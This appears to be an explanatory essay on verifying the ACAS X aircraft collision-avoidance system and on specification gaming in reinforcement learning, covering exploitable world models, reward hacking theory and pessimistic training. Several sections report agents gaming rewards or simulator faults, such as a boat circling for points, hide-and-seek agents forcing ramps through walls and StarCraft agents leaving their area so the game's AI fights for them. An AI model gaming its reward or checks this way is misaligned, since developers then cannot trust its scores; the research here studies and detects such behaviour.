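### Why many of the others were false alarms

When the ACAS X designers saw the first results, they objected that the safety conditions were too strict. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and issues a stronger one only if the danger persists. These mild advisories failed the check because, in the checking model, the pilot follows them forever.

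Suppose an intruder is 600 feet above a level aircraft, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and will meet it in 24 seconds. ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory. If the aircraft stays level, the two collide, so the advisory is a counterexample. But suppose ACAS X issues a second advisory after 10 seconds, to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Even if the pilot flies level for another 3 seconds before reacting, the aircraft will be about 236 feet below the intruder at the 24-second mark.

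In the 2016 paper, the researchers therefore introduced a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They calculated the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could take before the pilot responds to a second advisory, then checked whether the strongest available correction would still work.

The number of counterexamples fell from 14.95 billion to 278 million with a 3-second delay and a second advisory that takes effect 2 seconds later. The number ranged from 32 million to 899 million across all 16 combinations of delay and acceleration tested.

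The others may not all be false alarms. ACAS X could still correct a safeable advisory, but only if the table issues the correction in time. The researchers proved that no near collision will occur if every later advisory is safeable too. They also ran many of the original counterexamples through the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. This is good evidence for those cases but weaker evidence for the billions that nobody ran.

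The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, both are descending, and they are closing slowly. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest descent advisory is only 2,500, so descending faster won't avoid the intruder. If the pilot responds to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to a second one 7 seconds from the start, it is also too late to switch to a climb. An immediate advisory to climb would have left the pilot a way to avoid the intruder.

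Even some of these counterexamples may be harmless. Meeting the safeable conditions guarantees safety in the model, but failing them does not prove that a collision is possible. The designers also pointed to inaccuracies in the checking model, noting for example that aircraft climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue. The researchers turned counterexamples into short simulated encounters for the developers to use as stress tests, a reasonable way to sort through millions of them.

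The comparison may also have missed some faults. It checked only the grid points, and interpolation can make an advisory the best choice between points even when it is not the best at any of them. The researchers therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

### Putting the safe regions back into the design

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to use the safe regions with the development team in 2015.

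1. The designers could add a prohibitive penalty to the MDP for any advisory outside its safe region, and then optimise the table again. This is the most direct option, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty.
2. A separate component could check the final advisory in flight and replace it if necessary. This gives the strongest guarantee when the checking model's assumptions hold, but adds another part to the system.
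3. The safe regions could become one of the corrections that ACAS X already applies to its scores in flight. This fits easily into the existing software, though the designers would have to work out how the new correction interacts with the others.

All three would build the checking model's mistakes into the product. With the original safe regions, for example, ACAS X could not issue many of the mild early advisories its designers wanted, so pilots would get more disruptive instructions. The safeable conditions would reduce this problem.

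### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

The most obvious weakness in the proofs was the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) replaced that assumption with a game between two pilots. The pilot with ACAS X picks a vertical acceleration, and the intruder can then change its own acceleration any number of times. A confused pilot might do the wrong thing, even though real intruders don't try to cause collisions.

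No strategy can guarantee avoiding an intruder that is more agile in every way, so the proof needs a limit c on the intruder's vertical acceleration. The pilot can then avoid a collision by accelerating at a + c instead of a, which offsets any vertical acceleration by the intruder up to that limit. The safe region stays the same because it depends only on the aircraft's relative motion. If a is g/4 and the intruder can also accelerate at g/4, the pilot may need g/2, twice the minimum for an ordinary advisory.

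In another version, the intruder can change the horizontal closing speed, up to a known maximum, but cannot turn back, so an advisory must be safe at every possible closing speed. In the earlier head-on example without a delay, raising the maximum from 800 to 1,600 feet per second would increase the necessary starting distance from about 4,900 to 9,400 feet.

The original proof holds however the pilot complies, as long as the response is within the model's limits. The game proofs cover many more kinds of intruder, but they show only that the pilot has some response that avoids a collision, so safety depends on the pilot choosing such a response.

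### Neural-network versions

The ACAS X tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have tried compressing them into neural networks. This adds another possible source of error, because the networks only approximate the tables.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the safeable conditions to test networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified system loosely based on an early ACAS X prototype. They divided the dangerous situations into 42,032 small regions and searched each with Reluplex, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves there is none. Unlike the check of the ACAS X table, the search covers everything between the grid points. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 regions, about 9%.

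Some of these failures were serious, such as networks that gave no warning when a collision was imminent. Others appeared where the best advice switches from climbing to descending. In places, the safeable conditions require the switch at one exact point, so a network that is off by a tiny amount violates them. Julian and colleagues concluded that this requirement was too strict and began work on a looser one.

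Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied neural networks for a version of ACAS X that tells unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. They followed whole encounters, including every change of advice. They made almost every assumption in the system's favour, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight.

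They usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks directed it to turn back. A pessimistic model is an unlikely explanation, since the conditions were about as easy as they could be. It is still reasonable to ask how often such encounters happen.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. In Bak and Tran's tests, each batch of 1.5 million random encounters averaged about 17 near collisions for aircraft at the same altitude, but only 0.07 for aircraft whose vertical separation was changing. They proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a modified system that rounds its inputs before passing them to the networks.

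### Is ACAS X in use?

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, became part of the international standards in November 2022. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it is now replacing TCAS as airlines update their avionics. Since March 2025, European law has allowed larger aircraft to carry either system, FlightGlobal reported.

In the United States, ACAS X is approved but optional. That could change because of the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require ACAS X on large jets and on regional aircraft with 30 or more seats (AVI-GO, *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit*, 2026). The Senate had a competing bill, and in mid-November the victims' families were still urging Congress to act (Rose, *Families push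 more air safety measures as FAA grapples with system improvements*, 2026).

The 15 billion counterexamples came from a development version of the table, so we cannot infer from them how many faults remain in the equipment now flying.

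## Does a second model catch specification gaming?

The ACAS X table gave some bad advice because its estimates of horizontal timing were wrong. Training can make errors like this matter more, because it compares many policies and keeps the ones that score best. If a mistake in the model raises a policy's score, training tends to select that policy.

An agent can also score well in an unintended way because it is rewarded for the wrong thing. Both problems count as specification gaming, but a second model mainly helps catch mistakes in the first model. It usually can't expose a bad reward, since engineers tend to copy the reward from one model to the next.

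### A wrong reward or a wrong model?

Suppose the delivery robot's training map shows a shortcut through a yard. Taking the shortcut delivers the parcel early, which earns a bonus of 2, so its value in the simulator is 12. In reality, a fence crosses the yard, and a robot that tries the shortcut gets stuck and earns nothing.

| | Shortcut | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training model, no fence on the map | 12 | 9.9 | 7 |
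| Checking model with the fence | 0 | 9.9 | 7 |
| Checking model built from the training map | 12 | 9.9 | 7 |
| Real environment | 0 | 9.85 | 7 |

The checking model with the fence catches the mistake. The one built from the training map does not, however good its physics.

Now suppose there is no fence, but the shortcut crosses the customer's flower bed. The map is accurate, but the reward doesn't account for flowers, so the shortcut is worth 12 in training, in any accurate checking model and in reality. The engineers will find the problem only if they measure something the reward leaves out.

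*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, makes the same distinction between flawed objectives and flawed environments. Its example of a flawed objective is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. It would have scored much the same in a second simulator with more realistic water.

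A check in a second model can also give misleading results if it uses a bad reward. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D inside learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state. Singh then tested the policies in a separate model built with the physics engine MuJoCo, using the reward from the training code. Policies from two badly damaged simulators stood still. Because they never fell, their average returns ranked third and fourth among the nine simulators. Singh added a separate walking score, on which standing still scores 0.069 and the robot's published policy scores 0.942.

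### The formal definitions

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of reward hacking. Take two reward functions, R and R′, in one environment. They are hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π),

where J is the expected return. In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and changes the transition probabilities. Two models, P and P′, are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

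J_P(π) > J_P(π′) and J_P′(π′) > J_P′(π).

The shortcut and the road are such a pair, because the shortcut gets 12 and the road 7 without the fence, while the shortcut gets 0 and the road 7 with it. The bridge and the road in the original example are not such a pair, because the bridge has the higher return whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 5%. The bridge fails assurance only because of the safety limit, so a policy can fail a check without any model exploitation.

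The definition also covers cases that few people would call gaming. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies to balance a pendulum in one physics engine and tested them in another, repeating each experiment with 100 random seeds (*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*). The table shows average scores for one training algorithm, out of a maximum of 200.

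| | Tested in Bullet | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Bullet | 182 | 2.4 |
| Trained in MuJoCo | 112 | 199 |

Each engine's own policies score highest on it, so a typical policy from one engine and a typical policy from the other form an exploitable pair. But there is no sign that the policies use a trick. They may be fitted too closely to the engine they were trained on, and we can't tell from the scores which engine is closer to a real pendulum.

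### Why exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, under two conditions, two models are exploitable whenever they don't rank all policies identically. Each model must give different returns to at least some policies, and the policy set must include some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities.

To see why, suppose the robot can also take a ferry, which is worth 8 in each of two models. The first model gives the bridge a 1% chance of a fall, and the second gives it a 5% chance. Both rank the bridge first, the ferry second and the road third. But if the robot chooses at random, taking the bridge 38% of the time and the road otherwise, its expected return is 8.10 in the first model and 7.95 in the second. This policy is therefore better than the ferry in the first model and worse in the second.

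The general proof uses gradients. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, because it comes from solving a set of linear equations. The return therefore has a gradient in each model at any policy, which is the direction of change in those probabilities that raises the return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. Making that change and its reverse gives two policies whose returns rank in opposite orders in the two models.

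The only exception is when the gradients point the same way throughout the region. But the behaviour of a ratio of polynomials in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The proof uses this to show that the two models would then agree on every pair of policies.

The result also holds if we consider only policies close to the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But it assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and it doesn't establish how large the loss from a reversal is or whether training will lead to one. In the ferry example, choosing the wrong policy loses at most 0.1.

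Choosing from a short list of policies may not avoid the problem. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that, given a finite list and a mild condition, every reward function has another that ranks the list differently, by creating or breaking ties, without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such guarantee for transition models.

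Its counterexample has three policies. One earns 1 at every step whatever the transitions, one earns nothing, and the third always earns something in between. Every model ranks them the same way, so no two models can differ in their rankings, even harmlessly. The guarantee therefore fails, although nothing has been exploited. A short list of policies can be safe if both models happen to rank it the same way, but a list isn't safe just because it is short, as the two-policy example of the shortcut and the road shows.

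### Exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking

Suppose π scores higher than π′ in the training model but lower in a second model. We can reproduce this conflict inside the training model by inventing a new reward. For each state and action, we count how often each policy takes that action in that state, giving later visits less weight. The new reward is the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive, so the old and new rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. For the delivery robot, the new reward would be positive for driving on the road and negative for entering the yard.

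A reversed ranking therefore can't tell us by itself whether the reward or the model is at fault.

The rewriting doesn't work in the other direction, because changing the model can't always reproduce the effect of changing the reward. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and one reward function gives points for pressing the left button while another gives points for pressing the right. The return depends only on which buttons the agent presses, so changing what happens after a press doesn't change which button either reward function favors. If the designers wanted the right button but rewarded the left, the wrong policy will score best under every model that keeps their reward.

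### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact formula for the planning limit described earlier, within which no two policies can swap places by more than a tolerance τ in both models. If ε is again the largest one-step difference and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the longest safe effective horizon is

H = [ 1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε) ] / 2.

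The proof uses the tight form of the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference in any policy's return between the two models by B. For a reversal to exceed τ in both models, the differences for π and π′ must add up to more than 2τ. Their sum can't exceed 2B, so a reversal of that size is impossible when B is at most τ. Setting B equal to τ and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

With a tolerance τ of 1 and a one-step difference ε of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the model becomes a hundred times more accurate, the safe horizon grows to only 101 steps. A simpler but slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(τ/ε). Beyond the safe horizon, some pairs of models have a serious reversal, but a particular pair may not.

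This is one reason to plan only a few steps ahead in a learned model. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) plan three steps at a time and use a learned estimate of what comes later. Longer plans lowered performance on some tasks, and they suggested that the model may be inaccurate over longer horizons. The formula doesn't apply directly to their method, because the learned estimate can have its own errors.

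### What changes with a worst case over a set?

These theorems compare two models, but assurance often uses the worst case over an uncertainty set of models. The same safe horizon holds if every model in the set is within ε of the training model. A policy's return under each model is then within B of its return under the training model. The lowest of those returns is also within B, so the same argument applies.

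The proof that exploitation is unavoidable does not apply to the worst-case value over several models, because a minimum can have kinks and flat stretches. Suppose there are two models. In the training model, the bridge is worth 9.9, the ferry 8 and the road 7. In the other, every route is worth 7.5. The bridge and the ferry then tie with a worst-case value of 7.5, and the road has 7. No two policies have reversed order from the training model, even if we include random mixtures of routes.

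Using the worst case can also reverse a correct ranking. If the engineers allow for any chance of a fall up to 40%, the bridge's worst-case return is 6, which is below the road's 7. The real chance is 1.5%, so the bridge is still the better route, and the ranking reverses only because of the engineers' caution. Coverage holds here, so the bridge's real return is at least 6, but we can't tell from two correct lower bounds which policy is better.

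### How agents have exploited simulator faults

Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo in which two teams of agents learned to use boxes, ramps and walls. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the agents could move themselves without touching the ground. The hiders learned to force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle. Anyone watching a game can easily see both tricks, but the score records only who won.

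A second physics engine might have stopped the ramp trick, which relied on how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. It would probably not have stopped the box riding, which came from the developers' rules for how agents move. The developers would most likely have copied those rules into the new engine.

In another case, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw that the agents were leaving the area where they had control. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed the boundary.

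A learned simulator has stranger faults. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make the fireball disappear by moving a certain way. These tricks rely on errors in the network, so they don't work in the real game.

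Even physical tests can have this problem. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a steady electrical rhythm, and one design got a nearly perfect score. An oscilloscope showed that its output was unstable. The circuit was acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked steady during the two-millisecond test, but a test in another building might have given a very different result.

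Sometimes the evidence is weaker. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy for a robotic fish that commanded faster oscillations than the real motor could reproduce. The researchers plausibly argue that the policy was exploiting physics missing from their simulator, but they never ran this unconstrained policy on the fish, so they couldn't measure how much worse it would have done.

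### What happens when researchers retest policies?

In Singh's study, three policies clearly failed in MuJoCo, falling in every episode. They had been trained in simulators that Singh rebuilt from published code, where they earned imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A fourth policy, trained in the simulator that the original authors released, earned an imagined return of only 2.07 but fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. The imagined returns are only roughly comparable, since each comes from a different simulator and the rebuilt ones had no penalty for uncertainty.

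The rebuilt simulators were trained on about 8,000 recorded steps that contained no falls. At most 0.2% of the episodes they simulated ended in a fall. The policies had also reached states and commands far from the recorded data, where the simulators had no training data.

Improving the simulator's short-term predictions did not solve the problem. Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on MuJoCo data and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted MuJoCo better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. A simulator can get better at predicting recorded movements while getting worse at predicting the other movements a policy reaches during training.

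*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes a similar problem in a battle game with ten heroes. The policy controlled five of them and trained only in a learned model of the game. Its wins in the real game repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between 0 and 8 within a few updates. The reward inside the model correlated only weakly with the real results (0.23), much less than the number of kills in real games did (0.84).

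The policy was learning to stop fighting, both because its reward penalised deaths and because the learned model overestimated the experience points earned by playing safely. Kieto removed the death penalty and kept each new policy close to the one that had done best so far in real games. The learned model also kept training on the policy's latest games. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but neither did the game's standard opponent when it played against itself.

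Retraining the model improved both its predictions and the policy trained on it. The old model had predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but 1.79 times the real number in the final policy's games. The retrained model came within 16% of the real number. With the policy training method unchanged, switching to the retrained model raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

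*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a model with human judgements instead of new data. People would compare two imagined runs and choose the more realistic one. Asking which run does better at the task could make the model worse, because a robot that passes through a wall reaches its goal sooner. In a test on 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true maze, and human judgements might be less reliable. The test did not check whether an agent could still exploit the repaired model.

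*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* trains the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value. The simulator then learns to reduce that gap.

Many policies still perform well when retested in a second model. *UniLab* (2026) moved humanoid policies between two simulators in both directions, and the average error in joint position changed by at most 3 millimetres for a dance and 19 millimetres for a wall flip. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven learned models and tested them in a conventional simulator, where all of them improved on their starting point. On a bell-clicking task, the best went from 43.75% to 75% success, though the 75% somewhat overstates the improvement because it is the highest score reached during training.

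Results in a second simulator sometimes match results in the real world. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained a policy in Isaac Gym, then tested it in a simulator with more accurate soil and on a real excavator. The policy succeeded more than 90% of the time in both tests. A version trained without the main random variations in the simulator succeeded less than 20% of the time in both.

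### Gaming or ordinary model error?

A drop in score on the second model is weak evidence of gaming. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one robot policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. Other policies also did worse in the simulator, because it was too hard. But it never ranked a worse policy above a better one on this task, so there was no ranking error for a policy to exploit.

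Small reversals in policy rankings can be noise. On a fruit-serving task in the same study, one policy beat another by 8% to 4% in reality but lost by 12% to 20% in simulation. All the success rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials each, so the lead in reality could be a single success. *Uranus* (2026) also found one minor swap between the policy rankings from a learned simulator and a conventional one.

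A single setting can also cause a dramatic failure. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of a motor's rotor to zero by default, and *SKooP* (2026) reports that this causes failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive value, none of the reported runs failed. Nothing suggests that the policy had learned a trick. Engineers should check for mismatches like this one before they conclude that an agent is gaming its specification.

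Stronger evidence comes from comparing the trained policy with one that did not learn in the suspect model. If both do badly in the checking model, that model may be too hard or wrongly set up, but if only the trained policy does badly, it becomes more likely that it exploited the suspect model. For this comparison, Singh ran the robot's published policy in MuJoCo, where it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The robot could walk there, so the physics model alone didn't explain why the other policies fell every time.

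It also helps to follow the scores during training. If the policy keeps improving in the training model while getting worse in the checking model, as happened in Kieto's game, training is probably selecting for the model's errors. The most direct test is to correct the suspected error and see whether the policy loses its advantage. If adding the fence to the training map cuts the shortcut's value from 12 to 0, the policy chose the shortcut because the fence was missing.

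None of these tests shows that the checking model is right. If the checking map shows a fence that the yard doesn't have, the same reversal is a false alarm, and someone has to look at the yard itself to find that out.

### Errors that both models share

Agreement between models can be more misleading than disagreement, because disagreement gives engineers something to investigate. If both models leave out the same fence, a shortcut through it passes the check and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

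Whether a second model catches specification gaming depends on how accurate it is where the first model is wrong, because training steers the agent towards those errors. The second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose a robot is trained on a map of a town with 1,000 fences, and the map leaves out 10 of them. Training favours shortcuts through those 10 gaps. Two other maps are available for checking the robot's routes, and each also leaves out 10 fences, so both are 99% complete. One is an independent survey, and on average it will contain about 99% of the fences missing from the training map. The other is partly copied from the training map and has 9 of the same 10 gaps, so it will catch only one bad shortcut in ten.

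Models that look separate can share errors. The simulator that Singh studied estimates uncertainty by comparing five predictions, but the five predictors share 89% of their parameters. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, while a well-calibrated estimate would cover 68%. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated, though still far overconfident. Separate training also can't make up for gaps in the data. If five networks are trained on the same recording and it contains no falls, they may all predict that the robot will stay upright.

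*SimEX* (2026) used a more independent check. A coding agent developed robot behaviour in one simulator, and a second simulator stood in for the real robot. The two had different physics, contact calculations, objects, graphics and settings, and the agent couldn't inspect the second simulator's code or internal state. This reduces the chance of shared errors in the physics, but it doesn't help if both simulators have the same mistake in the task or the reward.

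Making the assurance model more pessimistic doesn't help either, unless the pessimism covers the error it shares with the training model. The engineers could take the worst case over models with every plausible level of friction, wind and battery charge, and the shortcut might still score higher than the road. If they built all those models from the same map, which omits the fence, the models omit it too.

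## When does training on a pessimistic model make an agent too cautious?

Engineers can build pessimism into the training model as well as the assurance model. The agent is then more likely to pass a pessimistic check, but any excess caution becomes harder to notice. If the assurance check rejects a robot's plan to cross a bridge, an engineer can look into the rejection and have the bridge inspected. But a robot trained on a pessimistic model never proposes crossing the bridge, so the engineer has no rejection to investigate.

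### Four pairings

Suppose the ordinary model gives the bridge a 1% chance of a fall and the pessimistic model allows any chance from 0 to 5%. Training now accounts for both the reward and the 2% safety limit. The table shows the outcome of each pairing for two possible real bridges.

| Training | Assurance | Result | Real chance 1.5% | Real chance 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Bridge accepted | Correct | False pass |
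| Ordinary | Pessimistic | Bridge rejected | False alarm | Correct |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | Road accepted | Safe, but loses 2.85 per trip | Correct |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Road accepted | Safe, but loses 2.85 per trip | Correct |

Ordinary training followed by an ordinary check tends to produce false passes, because neither accounts for the simulator being too optimistic. A pessimistic check catches the 3% bridge but also rejects the 1.5% one. Developers who retrain in the same simulator will get the same rejection again.

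Pessimistic training avoids those false alarms but loses reward. Engineers will notice the loss only if they also test a policy that training avoided. In the ordinary model, the bridge policy would earn 9.9, compared with 7 for the road, which might persuade them to inspect the bridge.

When training and assurance use the same pessimistic set, a well-trained policy is almost certain to pass, so passing adds little evidence that the policy is safe. If the set leaves out ice on the road, for example, neither step covers it, and a policy that is unsafe on ice can still pass.

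### Robust reward and robust safety

In the table, pessimistic training includes the safety limit. Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning leaves out that limit and looks only for the policy with the highest robust value. That policy still takes the bridge, so an agent can train on a pessimistic model and not be cautious enough.

Robust constrained reinforcement learning adds the limit. If C(π, P) is the expected cost of a policy, here its chance of a fall, and d is the limit, the problem becomes

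maximise over π: min over P in U of J(π, P), subject to max over P in U of C(π, P) ≤ d.

This forces the robot onto the road.

The pessimistic model rules out the bridge entirely only if the robot must always take the same route. Most of these methods limit the average cost, and a robot that picks the bridge at random on 40% of its trips has a worst-case chance of falling of exactly 2%. If the real chance of a fall is 1.5%, its return would be 8.14, and the loss would shrink from 2.85 to 1.71 per trip. An operator might still object to the robot using a forbidden bridge that often.

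In Bossens and Nitanda's task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart's average speed below a limit. To measure the effects of the limit and of an adversary that perturbs the physics separately, they trained one algorithm with and without each, then tested every version in 176 perturbed environments. The "penalised return" subtracts a large multiple of any violation from the return. These are the results after 200,000 training steps.

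| Training | Average return | Average penalised return | Lowest penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.9 | −231.1 | −819.0 |
| Robust | 62.8 | −425.9 | −2,196.0 |
| With the limit | 42.5 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| Robust, with the limit | 39.5 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

Robust training alone did not control the cart's speed. The apparent worsening from −231.1 to −425.9 may be noise, since two other algorithms improved slightly, but all three remained far below zero. The limit caused most of the loss in return. Adding robust training to the limit reduced return by another 3 points, or 7%, but raised the worst result from −17.8 to 12.3, which seems worthwhile.

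The trade-off was worse in a second task, managing an inventory. The robust version with the limit had a lower average return than the non-robust version (60.9 against 66.9) and a lower penalised return (−932.5 against −838.1). A variant with a different rule for setting the penalty for violations only matched the non-robust version, and none of the algorithms met the limit. The adversary may have made an already hard problem harder to learn.

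Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, also found that a robust policy can break a limit. In a simulated running task, the policy trained only for worst-case reward got the highest score of the three they compared but used more energy than the limit allowed.

They also tested a small grid with a short path past some hazards and a longer path around them. Moves always succeed in training but can slip in the test. An agent trained with a limit but no robustness took the short path, while one trained with their robust constrained method took the long one. If moves never slip in reality, the detour is wasted, like the delivery robot's trip by road.

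A lower score during training need not mean a lower score in use. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment instead of the total cost. In a similar running task, its policy scored lower than the others during training, where its physics was perturbed. In a test with a milder perturbation (1.5 against 2.0 in training), it stayed within the limit and scored highest.

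### One model cannot be pessimistic about everything

The environment with the lowest reward may also be the safest. Ma and colleagues construct a small example with two states. One is like a workplace, where the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and the other is like a charging point, where it has to spend a minimum amount of time. At work, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. From the charging point, it always returns to work.

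The worst case for earnings is 75%, because the agent spends more time away from work, but the worst case for charging is 25%. A developer therefore can't choose a single value that makes the simulator pessimistic about both.

The example also causes trouble for a common training method, which penalizes the agent for violating the limit and adjusts the penalty until the violations stop. Ma and colleagues use a charging requirement that no policy can meet, but the trouble also arises with an attainable one. If the discount factor is 0.5 and the requirement is half of the most charging the agent can guarantee, the best policy tries to leave on 47% of its steps at work, and its worst-case return is 1.70.

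No fixed penalty leads to that policy. If the penalty is low, the agent does best by never leaving, which breaks the requirement. If it is high, the agent does best by always trying to leave, which charges twice as much as necessary and lowers the worst-case return to 1.45. The agent is therefore either unsafe or too cautious, even though a policy in between is available. A method that keeps adjusting the penalty might still find the policy in between, but the usual proof that it will does not apply.

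Ma and colleagues use a method without penalty weights. It updates the policy to reduce violations of whichever limit is being broken, improves the reward once all limits hold, and saves the best acceptable policy found so far. They prove that the method gets close to the best safe policy, up to an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. Widening the set can therefore lower the reward in two ways, because the best safe policy earns less and the method may end up further from it.

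### Worst cases that can't happen together

An agent can also become too cautious because the worst case it trains on is impossible. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and strong wind can raise the chance of a fall on either to 5%. On any trip, the wind blows along only one of two valleys, so it can endanger only one bridge, and the other is perfectly safe. The true worst case for the whole route is therefore a 5% chance of a fall.

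A standard robust MDP gives a different answer. It takes the worst case at each bridge separately, which puts wind on both, and the chance of a fall becomes

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

With a limit of 6%, the robot would have to avoid a route that is acceptable in every environment that can really occur.

The cause is rectangularity. In the notation of Bossens and Nitanda, the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets:

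𝒫 = × over all (s, a) of 𝒫(s, a).

In a product, any choice at one bridge can go with any choice at the other, so if wind is possible on each bridge, the set must also include wind on both. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the choices for different actions in one state depend on each other, but choices in different states are still independent. It doesn't help here because the two bridges are different states.

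A guarantee from the larger set still holds, but the extra caution grows as the task gets longer. With ten bridges and wind on only one, the true worst case is still 5%, while the rectangular calculation gives 40%.

One remedy is to limit how many bad events the model allows. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes this. To check the two-bridge route, engineers can extend the state to record whether the wind has already struck. The second bridge is then safe if the wind struck at the first, and the recursion gives 5%. However, allowing up to k bad events multiplies the number of states by k + 1. Engineers also need evidence that a strike at one bridge rules out a strike at the other, because if a storm can cover both valleys, the earlier figure of 9.75% is correct.

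### Penalties where simulators disagree

Finding the exact worst case is difficult for a robot with many joints, so most roboticists use domain randomisation instead. They train one policy across many simulators with randomly chosen friction, mass and motor strength. The policy is trained to do well on average across these simulators, so it can still do badly in the worst case.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging over simulators can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. In a version of the paper's example, one action leads to a rewarding but costly state with a probability of 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality, and the limit on that probability is 55%. The agent chooses the action and breaks the limit in reality. Averaging doesn't help because every simulator underestimates the probability.

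Their method keeps the random simulators and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. If v(s, a) is the variance of those predictions, summed over the parts of the state, the agent trains with the cost

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

and has to keep the average of c̃ within the limit. The number λ sets the degree of pessimism. A delivery robot whose simulators disagreed only about the bridge would pay extra there and nowhere else.

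The argument for the penalty resembles the simulation lemma. A policy's real cost is at most its average simulated cost plus an error term. The error term is the sum of the gaps between the simulators and reality at the states the policy visits, multiplied by a factor for how strongly a change of state affects later costs. If the penalty is at least as large as the error term, the policy is safe in reality.

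Nobody can calculate the gap between the simulators and reality without real data, so As and colleagues use disagreement among the simulators as a stand-in. They prove that if reality is close to the mixture of simulators, this disagreement bounds the gap with high probability, up to a remainder that depends on how close it is. The proof excludes cases where the predictions barely vary. For example, if every simulator omits the same fence, they can all predict the same clear path, and the penalty is then zero even though the real path is blocked.

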